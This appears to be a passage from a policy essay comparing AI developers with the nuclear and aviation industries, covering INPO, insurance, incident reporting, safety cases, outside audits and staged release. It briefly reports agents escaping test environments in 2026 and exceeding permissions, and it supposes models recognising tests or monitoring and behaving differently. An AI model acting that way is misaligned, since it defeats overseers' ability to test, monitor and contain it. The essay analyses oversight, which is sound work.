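The nuclear regulator and the industry's mutual insurer reinforced peer pressure among plant owners. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes how INPO got two senior executives at one company removed by passing damaging information to the NRC, which could revoke licences. The insurer requires INPO membership and uses INPO's inspections to set premiums. But peer pressure can also hide problems. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer and embarrassing evidence began to emerge, other plant owners pressed for a settlement.

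Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, attributes INPO's creation to a law that made nuclear companies insure one another. The law matters, but Trout points out that Congress introduced this shared liability in 1975. The companies did not set up an effective body to police themselves until an accident frightened them.

Others have tried to copy INPO. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the co-chairman of the official inquiry said it might recommend a similar body for offshore drilling, alongside strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The oil industry set up a safety centre the next year, but placed it inside its main trade association, which also lobbies for the industry.

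INPO is struggling to draw in newcomers to the nuclear industry. In April 2026 only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors was taking part in INPO's supplier scheme. TerraPower became the first advanced reactor developer to join INPO that July, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). Nieh has defended cuts in NRC inspections by arguing that the industry's safety culture is very strong, which is close to the reasoning the Kemeny Commission criticised. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) argues that AI companies' demand for electricity is pushing regulators to reconsider long-standing nuclear safety rules.

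### Which of these conditions AI companies meet

In an October 2026 commentary, *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj proposes that AI companies follow the nuclear industry's example because, as in that industry, a serious accident at one company could harm all the others. The table compares the two industries' circumstances.

| Condition | American nuclear companies after 1979 | AI developers in late 2026 |
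|---|---|---|
| One company's accident damages the rest | Yes | Uncertain, since customers can switch to a rival |
| Competition for customers | Little, because most had regional monopolies | Intense |
| Inspection by experienced peers | INPO | No comparable body |
| Insurance that depends on inspection | Yes | Only for small and medium-sized failures, if at all |
| Regulator that can stop operations | Yes | In some places, with little experience of using the power |
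| Agreed measures of performance | Shutdowns, output, radiation doses | None |

Bhardwaj uses "hostage" in two senses that have opposite effects. Companies are hostages to one another when one company's disaster would ruin them all, so each wants its rivals to be careful. But Bhardwaj also uses the word for companies that may feel compelled to copy a rival's recklessness.

The self-driving industry gives some reason to doubt that a serious accident at one AI company would hurt the others. Cruise collapsed after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, but Waymo kept growing. A chatbot company might likewise gain customers from a competitor's scandal. A large enough catastrophe would probably turn the public against all AI companies, but none has happened yet.

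Even when an accident at one company would hurt them all, companies may not take precautions that would benefit the industry. Suppose an industry has five companies, and a precaution costs each one that takes it $30 million but reduces expected losses by $20 million for all five. A company that takes the precaution alone loses $10 million, but if all five take it, each comes out $70 million ahead. Companies therefore need some way to check that the others are taking it too. Trout sees the beginnings of one in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but thinks it has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw eight lessons for such bodies from aviation and nuclear power. Two of their seven recommendations are for national regulators.

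Cooperation among competitors also raises legal problems. In *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, Doctorow (2026) suspects that the largest companies talk about catastrophe because they want exemption from antitrust law and protection from Chinese rivals. A joint agreement to delay new models could serve their commercial interests. Peer inspection carries less of this risk, as long as the inspectors have no say over prices or release dates.

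Competing companies do not always race to deploy AI. In *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020), Will Hunt found that the aviation industry, though intensely competitive, had been slow to let machine learning control anything that lives depended on. Regulators wanted to know how software would behave in every foreseeable condition, which was hard to show for machine-learning systems. Hunt was writing before ChatGPT was released, about an industry that already had strict certification. His findings suggest that a demanding standard can restrain competitors once it exists, but they don't explain how a new industry would get one.

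### Objections to the comparison

An aircraft type stays in service for decades, whereas AI developers replace their models every few months. Each new model may fail differently, so its safety record has to start again. Wide use partly makes up for this by building the new record quickly. By the 3/*n* rule, a developer whose service handles a billion conversations a day could rule out, within a day, any immediately visible fault that occurs in more than about three conversations per billion. It could not rule out faults that take months to appear, such as a user's growing dependence. The organisation also outlasts the model, so much of what INPO inspects, such as staff training and the handling of faults, would carry over from one model to the next.

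A new model can reach millions of people on its first day, while airlines receive aircraft of a new type one at a time. Developers can copy the slower pace by releasing a model in stages. They can withdraw a faulty model from their own servers faster than an airline can ground a fleet. Withdrawing it does not help once they have published its weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone may have kept a copy.

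Tests can also harm outsiders, as they did when agents escaped in 2026. This is a good reason not to copy the rule that an aircraft needs full certification only before it carries the public. Nuclear practice is more useful, because a reactor is dangerous as soon as it runs. The explosion at Chernobyl happened during a test. Rickover put his prototype in a desert, and civil operators need permission before they load fuel. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) similarly want auditing and monitoring to begin in the earliest stages of AI development.

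There is no agreed count of AI accidents and no agreed measure of exposure. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), which introduced a public database, observes that aviation accidents happen in a well-defined setting, whereas people can use AI for anything. But the nuclear industry also had too few meltdowns to judge its progress by counting them, so it counted automatic shutdowns. An AI company could count how often an agent exceeds its permissions per million hours of work, if companies agreed on what a permission is. The measure would lose its value if managers rewarded low numbers, because staff would have a reason to stop looking for violations.

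People deliberately search AI systems for weaknesses, whereas physical hazards to aircraft, such as gravity, involve no intent. Other industries also face attackers, and nuclear plants employ armed guards. But engineers have usually treated safety and security as separate subjects, while an AI developer has to deal with both at once because one clever instruction can turn a useful function into a dangerous one.

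A model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Neither airlines nor nuclear plants have dealt with a machine that does this of its own accord, so their experience offers little guidance. The nearest precedent is a human fraud, in which Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to reduce emissions when they detected a laboratory test. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. AI developers can likewise monitor models in ordinary use, but a capable model might learn to recognise the monitoring as well.

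The most serious difficulty is that aviation and nuclear power became safer largely by learning from accidents. INPO was created because of Three Mile Island, and the World Association of Nuclear Operators because of Chernobyl. Japan's operators belonged to the association, but this did not prevent the 2011 accident at Fukushima. Kierans and colleagues cite research which found that the country's system had encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. If one AI accident could be irreversible, developers cannot rely on learning from accidents in the same way. The risk also grows with the number of developers. If ten companies each have an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a catastrophically dangerous model safe, the chance that at least one does so is about 40 per cent.

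Kroll and colleagues would not accept this framing. They reject questions about risk from hypothetical future systems because they think these draw attention away from the harm that existing systems do to people, especially those already at a disadvantage. They have a point, because present harms are measurable and an organisation that ignores them will probably handle larger ones badly. But users of their own method start by defining the losses a system must avoid, then work backwards to the conditions that could produce them, without first having to estimate a probability. A developer could include loss of control among those losses, and agents have already left their test environments.

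Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it can show that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. The lesson here is that AI developers must act on near misses rather than wait for a disaster to make them cooperate. The history is not encouraging, since the nuclear industry ignored its near miss at Davis-Besse.

### What AI developers could borrow

Amalberti warned that a young industry can go wrong by copying the tools of a mature one, so any tool that AI developers borrow from aviation or nuclear power needs to suit the current state of AI development.

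Confidential incident reporting looks like the easiest practice to transfer. *Beyond Training* (2026) discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis to improve the European Union's system for reporting AI incidents by separating reports from liability, as aviation does. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) recommends copying the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which requires plants to report many events that could lead to serious harm, even when they came nowhere near causing it. Developers would first have to agree on what to report. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the record of a workshop, noted that it was unclear which kinds of model behaviour would count as an incident.

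Aviation's promise of immunity for people who report errors may not work as well in AI development. Pilots accepted it because the FAA could otherwise have punished them. Employees of AI companies have more to fear from their employers than from a regulator, so a reporting system would have to protect them from dismissal. OpenAI's dispute with the three safety researchers it dismissed in 2026 would have tested that protection.

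Independent investigators would help more, and sooner. The NTSB could criticise both Uber and Arizona because it worked for neither, and it publishes its findings so that other companies can learn from them. AI developers already keep extensive logs of their agents' actions, so investigators would have plenty of evidence if they had the legal power to obtain it and a rule stopped companies from deleting it.

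A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that people can rely on a system for a particular use. British nuclear operators have written them since 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included the idea in their safety frameworks. Feakins and colleagues object that most AI versions begin too late, after the model is finished. Researchers test it, fail to find dangerous behaviour and argue that the company may release it. In older industries, the case begins with the first design decisions and continues until the system is retired, so it can change what engineers build.

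Even an established industry can produce a worthless safety case if the people preparing it are unwilling to conclude that the system is unsafe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who had prepared its safety case assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the work as a form-filling exercise and missed the hazard.

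Of the safety practices that AI developers could borrow from aviation and nuclear power, outside audits are the closest to being adopted. In December 2026 Reuters reported that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, under the voluntary accord announced at the White House in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what those controls must achieve. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Steinbock (2026), in *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks*, objects that it has no effective means of enforcement.

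Auditors' access limits what an audit can establish. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best practice of early 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the next, they see more confidential material and examine the whole company, including how it makes decisions about safety. They could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and the top two levels were not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues also warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, so they want automatic monitoring of fast-changing software between deeper reviews.

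Auditors whom companies choose and pay may hesitate to report bad news. Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA felt pressure, and an outside firm that reports problems can lose the client. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and that a separate body check their work. INPO reduces the problem because the whole industry pays for its inspections, so no single plant can dismiss its inspector. It also keeps its reports on individual plants confidential, which encourages candour but leaves the public to trust the regulator.

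Staged release requires the fewest new procedures, since OpenAI already used it for GPT-2 in 2019. For agents, developers should initially limit what the model can access as well as how many people can use it, because an agent with one user and unrestricted internet access can still harm strangers. They would need to widen its permissions in steps, beginning during training, and decide beforehand which events would make them stop.
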